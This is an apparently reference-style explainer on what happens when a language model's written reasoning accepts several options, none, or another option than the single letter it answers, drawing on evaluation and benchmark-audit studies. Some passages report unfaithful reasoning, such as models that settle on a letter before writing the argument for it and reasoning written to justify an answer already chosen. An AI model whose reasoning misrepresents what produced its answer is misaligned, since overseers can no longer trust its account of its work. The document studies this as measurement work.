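# When a Model's Reasoning Supports Several Options but It Must Answer with One Letter

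## Single-choice questions and how a model's answer is read

A single-choice question is a multiple-choice question that accepts exactly one letter as the answer. Schools and licensing boards have used the format for about a century, and AI developers now use it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may accept two of the options in its reasoning, or reject all of them, but it must still give one letter. That letter can conflict with the reasoning, and the usual way of marking these tests does not detect the conflict.

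*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines the multiple-choice format as a question plus a set of choices. Test writers call the right choice the key and the others distractors, which are wrong but plausible enough to attract someone with a particular misunderstanding. The format assumes that exactly one option is right and that the question's author has identified it, but this assumption can fail. The paper cites work on commonsense questions which found that people rate a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time.

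Multiple-choice questions are popular largely because they are easy to mark. Balepur and colleagues trace the format to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and credit automatic scoring for its later spread. To mark a language model's answer, a program only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one. Balepur and colleagues found that multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. Some of these tests no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models independently, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because models had saturated it. The company still runs the test on new models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each.

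Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, treats every multiple-choice question as having one correct answer unless the test author turns on a setting that allows several, according to its documentation page *Solvers*.

### Correct answer, best answer, forced choice

Some tests ask for the correct answer and others for the best one. The difference matters as soon as two options look right.

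NBME, which develops questions for the US medical licensing examination, divides multiple-choice questions into two families in its item-writing guide (2021). A "one-best-answer" question asks for a single response. A "true-false" question, in the guide's rather confusing terminology, asks for every response that applies, as in a select-all question. The guide illustrates the one-best-answer family with a 32-year-old man who has had spreading weakness in his limbs for four days, after a respiratory infection. The test-taker must choose the most likely of five diagnoses. The key is Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the guide notes that experts would call the other four somewhat likely too. All five can be ranked on a single scale of likelihood, and the distractors are wrong because they rank below the key.

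A question that opens with "Which of the following statements is correct?" is different because each statement is true or false on its own. WashU's *Writing Assessment Questions*, a guide for medical educators, calls such questions "thinly veiled true-false questions" and warns against them.

A model that reasons in writing has a different task when a question asks for the best answer than when it asks for the correct one. When asked for the best answer, the model can accept three options as reasonable and then rank them. But if it is asked for the correct answer and two options pass, either the question or the reasoning is flawed, and the instruction gives no rule for choosing between them.

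Prompts for language models are often less carefully worded than the medical guides. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several instructions. The loosest told the model to "select ONE of the listed options", and stricter versions added that it should give only a single letter or start its answer with one. Artificial Analysis asks for a last line of the form "Answer: A" but uses neither "correct" nor "best", so the wording of each question has to show which of the two is meant.

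Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a more insistent prompt. It includes "Choose the best answer from the options provided", a request for a single letter, and "You must pick an answer choice." The last sentence makes the question a forced choice, in which the model must pick exactly one option even if several, or none, seem right. Their default prompt also contains the line "Make sure your reasoning supports your final answer choice." A model can obey that line by choosing the letter its reasoning supports, or by writing reasoning that supports a letter it was going to give anyway. The finished text may look the same in both cases.

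None of these prompts covers what to do when two options seem right. A model has to infer from the format that it should choose one and say no more, or perhaps choose one and mention the other.

Prompt wording can also change which letter a model favors for reasons unrelated to what the options say. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt that showed the answer format with a dummy question ending in "Answer: C". On survey questions about public issues, with the options shuffled, Llama2-70b-Chat then gave C the highest probability of the listed letters about 85% of the time. With the instruction to start with a single letter, it did so 32.1% of the time.

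### Three places to read an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a lone letter such as B is normally one token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A tester can look at those probabilities or read the text the model writes. If the model has a separate channel for its thinking, the tester can read that too.

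**Letter probabilities.** The tester gives the model the question and its options, ending the prompt just before the answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows a typical template, which begins with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)" and ends with "Answer:". The tester then looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, ignores every other token, and records the most probable letter. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60, B 0.20, A 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each. The tester discards "Sure" and rescales the rest to sum to one, so B gets 0.50, A 0.25, and C and D 0.125 each. The recorded answer is B, although the model would most likely have begun with "Sure" if it had generated freely.

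This method needs no generated text and gives the same result every time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* calls it the standard for evaluating models during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they could not always produce an answer in a clean format. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used it for models with downloadable weights and relied on written answers for closed ones.

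A variant dispenses with letters. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes "cloze" scoring, in which the tester appends each option to the question separately and asks how probable its wording is. The model never sees the options side by side. For an option y made of n tokens, following a question x, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* computes

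score(y) = (1/n) × Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

and takes the option with the highest score. The sum adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by n reduces the penalty that a long option would otherwise suffer for having more tokens.

Neither version shows whether the model would judge each option correct on its own. Rescaled letter probabilities must sum to one, so two options cannot both score above one half, even if the model would accept both when asked about each separately. A split of 0.50 to 0.50 could equally come from a model that accepts both options or from one that treats only one as correct but cannot determine which. Cloze scores need not sum to one, but they measure how probable a string of words is, so a true statement with odd wording can score low.

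A tester can let the model write a reply and then find the letter in the text. The reply may be only a letter, or it may include a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out in steps before the answer. Inspect leaves chain of thought off by default for multiple-choice questions, but a test author can request it. Because each token depends on the text before it, the reasoning then becomes part of the input from which the model produces its letter. Whether the reasoning actually determined the letter is a harder question, that of faithfulness.

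An evaluation also needs a way to identify which letter the reply gave. Artificial Analysis searches the text for set patterns and takes the last match, so that a model can correct itself. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second model to read the reply, and this model can report that there is no clear answer or that several answers conflict.

Letter probabilities and the written reply can disagree. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The first token, "A", is a valid option letter, but the reply chooses C. Wang and colleagues tested six chat models on MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, and found that the most probable first letter differed from the option chosen in the text on 9.0% to 51.4% of questions,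 depending on the model. Those models are old now, and the prompt let them open with a preamble or a refusal.

The letter a model writes and the letter it rates most probable differ much less often when the prompt leaves room only for a letter. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, asked for a single letter and had the model continue directly from the word "Answer:". They tested 13 versions of small open models. The written letter matched the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time, except in two base models (models without later training as assistants) that sometimes wrote no letter. The models wrote no reasoning before the letter, so the result doesn't show whether a letter agrees with reasoning that comes before it.

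Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before replying. The models do this work in a thinking channel, a stretch of output that software can separate from the reply. For example, Artificial Analysis counts reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately for GPQA Diamond on its *All evaluations* page. Hase and Potts produce the same layout using only instructions, which have the model put its thinking between one pair of tags and its letter between another.

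When a model reasons in a separate channel, its reply to a single-choice question may be just "B", so comparing the letter with the reasoning requires both channels. Telling a model not to reason does not always stop it. Hase and Potts changed the prompt for OpenAI's gpt-oss models to say "Do not reason through the question before answering", but the outputs they print for gpt-oss-120b still contain sentences of reasoning before the letter.

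### Notation, and one question answered four ways

Three symbols are enough to compare a model's reasoning with its answer. The endorsement set, E, contains the options that the reasoning, taken as a whole, accepts as correct, and |E| is the number of options in it. The output letter, a, is the single letter that the model gives as its final answer and that the test scores. The key, K, is written as a set because a select-all question can have several correct options, but for a single-choice question it has one member.

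Take this question, with K = {B}:

Which month has 28 days?
A. January
B. February
C. April
D. June

Most people immediately answer February. A model that reasons in writing could read the question in at least three ways. If it takes "has 28 days" to mean exactly 28 in an ordinary year, only February qualifies and |E| = 1. If it takes the phrase literally, every month has at least 28 days, so all four options qualify and |E| = 4. If it requires exactly 28 days in every year, February fails because it has 29 in leap years, so no option qualifies and |E| = 0.

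| Conclusion of the reasoning | E | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only February has exactly 28 days in an ordinary year | {B} | B | 1 |
| Every month has at least 28 days | {A, B, C, D} | B | 1 |
| Every month has at least 28 days | {A, B, C, D} | D | 0 |
| No month has exactly 28 days in every year | { } | B | 1 |

In the last row, E is empty because the model considered the options and accepted none. E is undefined when the tester has no reasoning to read, either because they read letter probabilities straight after the question or because the model gives only a letter and has no accessible thinking channel. Statements about conflict between reasoning and answer don't apply in these cases.

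The score is 1 if a belongs to K and 0 otherwise, regardless of E. Three rows of the table earn full marks, but only the first describes a model that judged February right and the other months wrong, which is what someone reading a results table would naturally take a correct answer to mean. The two middle rows contain identical reasoning but get opposite scores. A model that accepted all four months and picked one at random would be marked correct a quarter of the time, the same rate as a model that knew nothing about calendars and guessed.

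One question about months hardly matters, and a good test author would have written "exactly 28 days in an ordinary year". But people use scores from these tests to choose between models, and they usually see only the total. The problem is worse for questions with no answer key. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have adopted the single-choice format to study the moral beliefs and political opinions that models express. These studies treat the chosen letter as the model's view, so a model that judged two positions equally defensible, then picked one because the prompt required it, is counted as supporting that position.

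## What counts as an inconsistency between reasoning and letter

A single-choice test compares the output letter, a, with the key, K. To find an inconsistency, a tester must instead compare a with the endorsement set, E. The literature has no settled names for the kinds of mismatch between a and E, so the three labels in this table were coined for this reference.

| Label | Condition | Small example |
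|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | E has at least one member, and a is not in E | The reasoning accepts only C; the letter is A |
| Unresolved choice | E has two or more members, a is one of them, and the reasoning gives no ground for preferring it | The reasoning accepts A and C and stops there; the letter is A |
| Reasoned choice | E has two or more members, a is one of them, and the reasoning explains why it is the best of them | The reasoning accepts A and C but adds that A covers more cases; the letter is A |

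A response can have at most one of these labels. Many have none, because a model ordinarily accepts one option and gives its letter.

A model that accepts no option also gets no label. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 responses from eight small language models and decide which option each response meant. In one question, the model had to find the probability that neither of two people's numbers is the square of the other when each person picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. The right answer is 0.95, because 5 of the 100 pairs fail the condition. The model calculated 0.91, said that no option matched, and gave no letter. If the prompt had forced it to give one, any letter would have fallen outside E, and calling that a contradiction would have penalized the model for following the prompt.

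A reason for preferring an option has to concern how well that option answers the question. "I'll go with A" states a choice without giving such a reason. The reason can be a guess about what the question's author meant. In the question about which month has 28 days, a model could accept all four months on a literal reading and then choose February because the author most likely meant exactly 28.

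Suppose the reasoning accepts both A and C and says C is more precise, but the model answers A. Under the table, this is an unresolved choice because the reasoning gives no reason to prefer A. That label is too lenient if the question asks for the best answer, so testers should record such cases separately.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) instead counts a response as consistent if the answer reflects the conclusions or direction of the reasoning, even if the reasoning first hedges or explores several options. It lists six kinds of inconsistency. "Reasoning reversal", where the reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another, is close to contradiction as defined above. "Contradictory reasoning" and "apparent confusion" are faults within the reasoning, while "absent" and "perfunctory" reasoning may leave too little text to establish E. "Reasoning abandonment"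 covers answers that ignore considerations raised earlier. An unresolved choice does not clearly fit this scheme. A judge could pass it as consistent, because the reasoning does lead to A, or flag it as abandonment, because the response drops the case for C without explanation.

### Wrong answers, label slips, misread letters and unfaithful reasoning

An answer is wrong when a differs from K, whatever the reasoning contains. A model that reasons to a false conclusion and gives the matching letter is wrong but consistent.

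A label slip pairs the right option text with the wrong letter. Molfese and colleagues give the example of a reply that names Paris as the capital of France but labels it A, when A was Berlin and Paris was C. The letters alone contradict each other, since E = {C} and a = A. But the text after the letter shows that the model meant Paris, so it makes more sense to treat the mistake as clerical. If the reply had been only "A", nobody could have distinguished the slip from a real contradiction. Label slips seem to be rare. The annotators found 2 in their 1,000 responses, compared with 23 responses that had conflicting answers.

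An extraction error occurs when the extractor, the rule or model that reads the finished response, records a letter the model did not give. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows several extractors producing different results from a single response. One failed, another took its answer from the thinking channel, and another picked up a "C" that was a unit of measurement in the option's text. If a letter recorded this way conflicts with the reasoning, the extractor caused the inconsistency.

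Reasoning is unfaithful if something other than the written steps produced the answer. Santano points out that a reader can check consistency from the transcript alone. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment, such as adding a hint to the prompt and measuring what changes.

Consistency, correctness and faithfulness can each hold without the other two. For example, the question "What is 17 × 6?" has the options A. 96, B. 102, C. 112 and D. 108, so K = {B}. The second column below gives the assumed source of each letter, which a reader could not know from the response.

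| Written reasoning | What produced the letter | Letter | Consistent | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 52 = 112, which is option C | A hint in the prompt that favored C | C | Yes | No | No |
| 60 + 52 = 112, which is option C | Recall of the product from training | B | No | Yes | No |
| 60 + 42 = 102 | The written sum, then a slip in looking up the letter | A | No | No | Yes |

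A model may settle on a letter before it writes the argument for it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final letter from the reasoning written so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes predicted the letter with high accuracy from the beginning, while another model that read only the text could not identify it until much later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the probes and the text-reading model improved at closer rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. An early prediction does not prove that the later text had no influence on the answer.

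A correct answer can also follow reasoning that supports a different answer. *CORA* (2026) found that when models reasoning about images gave inconsistent responses, the final answer was correct more often than the one the reasoning implied, so replacing the final answers with the implied ones would have lowered the score on those responses.

### Does one letter contradict two endorsements?

The definitions above treat a letter that belongs to E as something short of a contradiction. A strict reader could object that one letter always contradicts a multiple endorsement:

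1. In its reasoning, the model asserts that A and C are both correct.
2. By answering "A", the model asserts that A alone is correct.
3. Those two assertions cannot both be true.

If all three premises hold, unresolved choices and reasoned choices are both contradictions. But each premise can fail, and the weakest is the claim that "A" means "A alone".

Reasoning often supports options to different degrees, so whether the model accepted both A and C can depend on how much support counts as acceptance. Let s(x) be how strongly the reasoning supports option x, and let t be the minimum support that counts as acceptance. Then E contains every option with s(x) ≥ t. If s(A) = 0.9 and s(C) = 0.6, E is {A, C} when t = 0.5 but only {A} when t = 0.7. A phrase such as "C is also plausible" does not specify which t to use. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) describes the same problem for test-takers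 on questions that ask for every true option. They must decide how true a statement has to be, and too often they end up guessing what the author had in mind.

A model may also accept C early and withdraw it later. E covers the reasoning as a whole, so a withdrawn option no longer counts. The premise can be relied on only when the model explicitly states that both options are correct and never retracts this.

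Choosing one letter on a single-choice question doesn't deny the other options, just as a citizen of two countries who fills in a form with one box for nationality isn't denying the other citizenship. In ordinary conversation, a short answer often does rule out the alternatives. If someone asks which shops open on Sunday and hears "the bakery", they will usually conclude that the others are closed, because the speaker was free to mention another shop. A model that must answer with one letter isn't free to add another option.

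A forced-choice prompt, such as the one from Hase and Potts, makes the letter even less like a claim. A model that has accepted both A and C and then answers A may just be following the instruction to give one letter.

However, the requirement to pick one option restricts only the letter, so it doesn't excuse misleading prose around it. If a model has accepted both A and C and has room for a sentence, it can write "A, although C also fits". Writing "the correct answer is A" instead implies that there is only one correct answer. The requirement also doesn't explain why a model that accepted only C would answer A, since C would have satisfied it equally well. A contradiction as defined in the table therefore still counts as an inconsistency despite this objection.

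The two assertions contradict each other only if "correct" means the same thing in both. On a best-answer question, such as the one about the man with spreading weakness, it does not, because the letter only ranks one acceptable option above the rest. In the notation above, the reasoning implies that s(A) and s(C) are both at least t, and the letter adds that s(A) is greater than s(C), so both can be true. On other questions too, the letter might express only a ranking if models choose whichever option seems least wrong, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) hypothesizes.

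But options can be ranked only if they can be compared on a common scale. NBME gives a deliberately flawed example question that asks which statement about pseudogout, a joint disease, is true. The options cover different aspects of the disease, including heredity, joint pain, how often it occurs in women, and drug treatment. Each statement is true or false regardless of the others, so it makes little sense to ask whether the one about women is truer than the one about pain. Nova Southeastern University's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice*, a list derived from 46 textbooks, accordingly treats "best answer" and "correct answer" as separate formats and tells question writers to use one or the other. When a question asks for the one correct statement and the model calls two correct, there is a real inconsistency because "correct" means the same thing both times.

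So the argument succeeds when a model accepts two options without qualification on a question with absolute answers and then, without being forced, presents one as the correct answer. The table would still list that response as an unresolved choice, because the label means only that a belongs to E and that the reasoning gives no grounds for preferring it. Whether the model has also contradicted itself depends on the wording of the question and the prompt.

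### Two published responses

Molfese and colleagues print a model's response to a question about the continent where most Venus figurines, small prehistoric statues of women, have been found. The options are Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia, in that order. The model writes that most of them, over 70%, come from Europe, and ends with "Answer: B. Africa".

The model accepted only A in its reasoning (E = {A}) but answered B (a = B), so the response is a contradiction. It is not a label slip, because "Africa" is option B. The objections to the three-premise argument don't apply either, because the model accepted one option, did not withdraw it, and could have followed any instruction to choose by answering A. Researchers can also try to provoke this kind of mismatch with adversarial pressure, as *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) does.

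Another response in the same paper concerns the function f(x) = x³ + 2x² − 9x − 18. The question asks which of these statements is true:

A. f(x) = 0 has three real solutions.
B. f(x) ≥ −18 for all x ≥ 0.
C. f(x) ≤ −18 for all x ≤ 0.
D. f(x) is decreasing for x ≤ −3.

The model takes the options one at a time and declares each of them the correct answer, so E = {A, B, C, D}. In fact only A is true:

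- **A is true.** The function factors into (x + 3)(x + 2)(x − 3), so it equals zero at −3, −2 and 3.
- **B is false.** At x = 1 the function is 1 + 2 − 9 − 18 = −24, which is below −18.
- **C is false.** At x = −1 it is −1 + 2 + 9 − 18 = −8, which is above −18.
- **D is false.** The slope is f′(x) = 3x² + 4x − 9, and at x = −3 that gives 27 − 12 − 9 = 6. A positive slope means the function is rising there.

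The model ends its case for B by noting that 1782 is greater than −18, and its case for C by noting that −64 is less than −18. Each comparison uses a single number, which can disprove a statement about every x in a range but cannot prove it.

The size of E alone doesn't show how many options belong in it. The model accepted four options here, which might suggest a badly written question. The question is of the kind that WashU warns against, but it has exactly one right answer, so three of the four endorsements are mistakes.

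Taken literally, "the correct answer is A" and "the correct answer is B" contradict each other, because each implies that only one answer is correct. On this reading, the model's reasoning is inconsistent even before it gives a final letter, which is worse than endorsing several options. A more charitable reading is that the model checked each statement separately and used "the correct answer is" to mean that the statement was true.

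It is also unclear which letter the model gave. The human annotators found no valid answer in the response. xFinder, a model trained to extract answers, recorded A, which earns full marks, but an extractor that took the last option declared correct would have recorded D, which earns none. The response is an unresolved choice under either letter, because both are in E and the model never compares the options.

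### Combined options, changes of mind and options that depend on one another

Some options refer to other options. Molfese and colleagues quote a question about interfering light. Option A is that the light can build up to more than the sum of its amplitudes, B is that it can cancel completely, C is "Both of these" and D is "Neither of these". The model wrote that overlapping waves can build up or cancel each other, then answered A.

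A tester who counts only the options the model discussed gets E = {A, B} and an unresolved choice, but support for both A and B implies C, "Both of these." Drawing that inference gives E = {C} and a contradiction, and it fits the question better because A is only part of the answer. The annotators' guidelines list this response as a conflicting answer.

If we draw the inference for the model, we may be crediting it with a step it never took. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, tested questions whose options join two answers with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". For a question about what to write on a whiteboard with, "a marker and a dry-erase pen" is right and "a marker and chalk" is wrong. On commonsense questions with "neither/nor" options, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a macro-F1 score (performance averaged over the possible answers) of at most 13.9 out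 of 100 when it chose among the combined options directly. The score rose to 76.8 when the model judged each component separately and a program combined the judgments. The program could assume that exactly one option was valid, but methods that didn't assume this scored only a few points lower overall. A 70-billion-parameter model also stayed below 30 on "neither/nor" when it chose directly. These models are well behind the current best, so the gap may be a different size in stronger models.

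Adding "All of the above" to a question seems to barely change how models compare with one another. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) added it as a fifth option and found a correlation of 0.990 between models' performance with and without it. But it was never the right answer in that experiment, so the result doesn't show whether models choose it when their own reasoning calls for it. Test authors have other reasons to avoid combined options. Nova Southeastern University advises against them in its list, and NBME has retired the A/B/Both/Neither layout that the question about light uses.

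"None of the above" causes a different problem on best-answer questions. A model may identify A as the best treatment listed but also identify a better one that the list omits. Its reasoning then supports A if A is compared only with the other options, but "None of the above" if A is compared with every possible treatment. NBME recommends replacing "None of the above" with a specific option, such as a statement that the patient needs no drug treatment at this time.

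A model's reasoning can also change direction partway through. Santano gives an example from SAD, a test of models' knowledge about themselves and their situation. The question showed Gemini 3.1 Pro some software build files and asked which stage of its development such text would come from. The model leaned toward pretraining, option D, for most of its reasoning. At the end it noted that the question's framing suggested a dataset for evaluating models and wrote that this "points towards an evaluation context", which was option A, but it answered D.

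If a later conclusion replaces an earlier one, E = {A} and the response is a contradiction. Santano's scanner, which uses Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge, reached the same verdict with high confidence. That verdict could still be wrong, because the model's last remark may be about the origin of the question rather than the build files, in which case the model never withdrew D. Santano also had only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which could omit a further reversal.

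Some empirical evidence supports letting the later view prevail. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where their probes also detected large shifts in the predicted answer. A written change of mind therefore tends to accompany a real one, although results were inconsistent on whether the two coincide within a response.

Finally, whether some options are right depends on the other options in the list. If a question asks which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors, rock is right when the other option is scissors but wrong when it is paper. This is also true of best-answer questions, to a lesser degree. If Guillain-Barré syndrome were missing from NBME's list of diagnoses, polymyositis would become the best answer, because the guide ranks it next.

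When rock, paper and scissors are all options, they can't even be ranked, because each hand beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. A model could accept all three because each beats another hand, or reject all three because none beats both of the others. Asking about each hand separately would not recover E, because "Does rock win?" has no answer until the other hand is known.

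## Why a model endorses several options

When a model accepts two or more options in its reasoning, the question has several defensible answers, the model has accepted an option it should have rejected, or both. The score doesn't distinguish these cases.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the distractors is "does not change". If the atom emits one alpha particle, which lowers the atomic number by two, and two beta-minus particles, which each raise it by one, the atomic number stays the same and both options are correct. A model that works this out and accepts both has reasoned correctly, while a model that accepts "zero" and "decreases by two" has made a mistake. Both models have |E| = 2, and both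 get full marks if they answer "zero".

Let T be the set of options that are right on a fair reading of the question, regardless of the key. On a sound single-choice question that asks for the correct answer, T and K are the same. The table shows what can happen when K = {B}.

| Options that are right (T) | Options the model accepts (E) | Assessment of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, B} | Correct, on a flawed question |
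| {B} | {A, B} | Over-acceptance: the model should have rejected A |
| {A, B} | {B} | Incomplete: the model missed A |
| { } | { } | Correct, on a question with no right option |

If A and B are both right but the key lists only B, a model that accepts only B appears correct when graded against the key, because the options it endorses (E) match the keyed answer (K). A subject expert has to recheck the question to find the options that are actually right (T). Best-answer questions are the exception, because a model can correctly accept several options as long as it ranks the keyed one first.

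### Questions with more than one right answer

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) has the most careful count for a major test. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 5,700 in all. They judged first whether the question and its options were clear, then how many options were correct, and finally whether the answer key matched the correct option. A question had "multiple correct answers" if a test-taker could defend more than one option, for instance because an option meant to be wrong was a synonym of the keyed answer.

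The experts put 39 questions in this category. Professional law had 11, formal logic 9 and virology 4, while 45 subjects had none. After weighting each subject by its size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 1.54% of MMLU's 14,042 questions have several right answers and 0.62% have no right answer. They estimated that 6.49% have an error of some type, including unclear wording and wrong answer keys.

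The 1.54% estimate depends heavily on professional law, MMLU's largest subject. Law has 1,534 questions and accounts for about 169 of the roughly 216 questions that the estimate implies. The researchers found 11 cases in a sample of 100 law questions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19% in law, and so about 1% to 2.4% for the whole test. They also measured agreement between annotators in five subjects, but law was not among them.

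The answer key for one formal logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but wrongly rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C. Both mean that F and L hold and C does not, so a model that accepts both is right. The law questions assume US law without clearly distinguishing between jurisdictions, so a model that considers several jurisdictions could reasonably accept more than one answer.

BenchMarker covers more tests but uses language models as judges. Balepur and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, checking them against a 19-rule rubric that educators use for exam questions. In seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions broke at least two rules. Most of the rules concern things like clarity, grammar and implausible distractors, so a question that breaks one seldom has a second right answer. The flaws still affected results. Ten models averaged 75% across the benchmarks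 on questions that broke two or more rules and 84% on the rest. Removing the flawed questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first.

The audit compares benchmarks with their revised versions and separately reports the share of questions with more than one right answer. That share fell from 18% in HellaSwag, a commonsense test, to 4% in GoldenSwag, its cleaned-up version. But the share of questions with a distractor that is actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro.

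The researchers attribute the rise in MMLU-Pro to distractors written by language models. However, MMLU-Pro also has ten options per question instead of four, so there are three times as many distractors that could turn out to be right. Suppose each distractor has the same independent chance p of being correct. If 10% of questions with three distractors have at least one correct distractor, then

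1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.10

and p is about 3.5%. With nine distractors, the share becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁹ = 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The longer lists could therefore account for the whole rise, even if the new distractors were no worse than the old ones. Either way, making a test harder by adding options makes it more likely that a careful model will find two right answers.

The 10% for MMLU is also more than six times the experts' estimate. Part of the gap may come from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked whether each question had a single best answer. A judge that accepts too many options will count too many questions as flawed. The experts' figure is safer for MMLU, and it implies that flawed questions can explain only a small share of multiple endorsements on that test.

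### Wrong options that models accept

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* is the most direct study of over-acceptance. It tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on questions from MMLU and MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset. It excluded questions that required reasoning, such as mathematics questions.

Models sometimes change their answer when the options are in a different order, so a single right answer may be luck. To rule this out, the researchers presented each question with its options in every possible order (24 for a four-option question). For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly every time. They then turned each option into a separate statement and asked the model whether the statement was true. In another test, they replaced the right option with "None of the above", which became the right answer.

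The table gives accuracy on the MMLU questions, in percent, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Statements with the right option | Statements with a wrong option | "None of the above" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 70.3 | 52.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3 | 43.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 23.7 |
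| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 |

Llama 3 70B accepted 58.3% of the wrong options on questions it had answered correctly in every order. On a question with three wrong options, it would accept 0.972 + 3 × 0.583, or about 2.7 options on average. For GPT-4o the average is about 1.8.

The researchers hypothesized from these results that models choose the least incorrect option. A single-choice question tests only whether the right option has the highest support s(x). Asking about each option separately also tests whether the support for the wrong options falls below the threshold t.

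These averages come from judgments the model made about each statement without seeing the other options. They don't come from a chain of thought, so they are not endorsement sets in the usual sense. A model that compares the options in writing might notice that B is a better answer than A and so reject A.

The paper supports its hypothesis with four more experiments of varying strength. In one, the researchers replaced the correct option with meaningless tokens and told the models they could reply "no answer". After seeing worked examples, GPT-4o gave that reply on 59.5% of the MMLU questions and GPT-4o-mini on 32.8%. On the rest, they usually chose a wrong option.

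In the second experiment, the researchers measured how much probability four open models gave to "yes" when they accepted a statement. On MMLU, the average for the most strongly accepted wrong option was between 86.0% and 99.4% of the average for right options. But the average for wrong options includes only those the model had accepted, so it had to be fairly high. The result shows that models accept wrong options with nearly the same confidence as right ones, but not how often they accept wrong options.

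The other two experiments used questions that the models had answered incorrectly. When the researchers asked for every plausible correct option, GPT-4o's selection on MMLU included the right option 89.9% of the time and its original wrong choice 90.8% of the time. They concluded that the models also recognize the right option as correct, only less so than the one they chose. However, asking for every plausible option encourages models to select many, and the paper doesn't report how many they selected. A model that selected all four every time would have scored 100% on both measures.

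Finally, the researchers replaced each model's original wrong choice with meaningless tokens. The models then chose the right option on 30.9% to 58.0% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. Since three real options remained, guessing among them would be right 33.3% of the time, so the lower results are no better than chance.

### Could a bias towards "yes" explain the result?

A model that tends to answer "yes" will do well on true statements and badly on false ones, whatever it knows. A simple model of guessing shows how large the effect could be. Let k be the share of statements the model can judge correctly, and let b be the probability that it answers "yes" to the others. Then:

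accuracy on true statements = k + (1 − k)b

accuracy on false statements = k + (1 − k)(1 − b)

The two accuracies add up to 1 + k. For Llama 3 70B, k = 0.972 + 0.417 − 1 = 0.389, and b is about 0.95. A model that could judge only 39% of the statements and said "yes" to nearly all the others would get the same scores. For GPT-4o, k is about 0.68 and b about 0.85.

The results are compatible with a strong bias towards "yes", but bias cannot be the whole explanation, because a k of 0.389 is very low for questions that Llama 3 70B had answered correctly in every option order. The model was much better at choosing between options than at judging them one at a time. This supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which a correct letter shows that the model ranked the options correctly but not that it could have rejected each distractor on its own.

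A tester could measure the bias by asking both whether each option is correct and whether it is incorrect. A model that answers "yes" to both is agreeing with the questions rather than judging the option. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people. It also criticizes earlier work for adding phrases such as "don't you agree" to questions. The wording matters because it isn't always clear whether "yes" to such a question means agreement.

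In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged 20,394 wrong answers to medical questions about images, without knowing which of the six had produced each one. Every acceptance was therefore a mistake, and the researchers could tell whether a judge was lenient towards all errors or favored its own. Applying this design to distractors could show whether a model accepts wrong options indiscriminately or only those it is inclined to choose.

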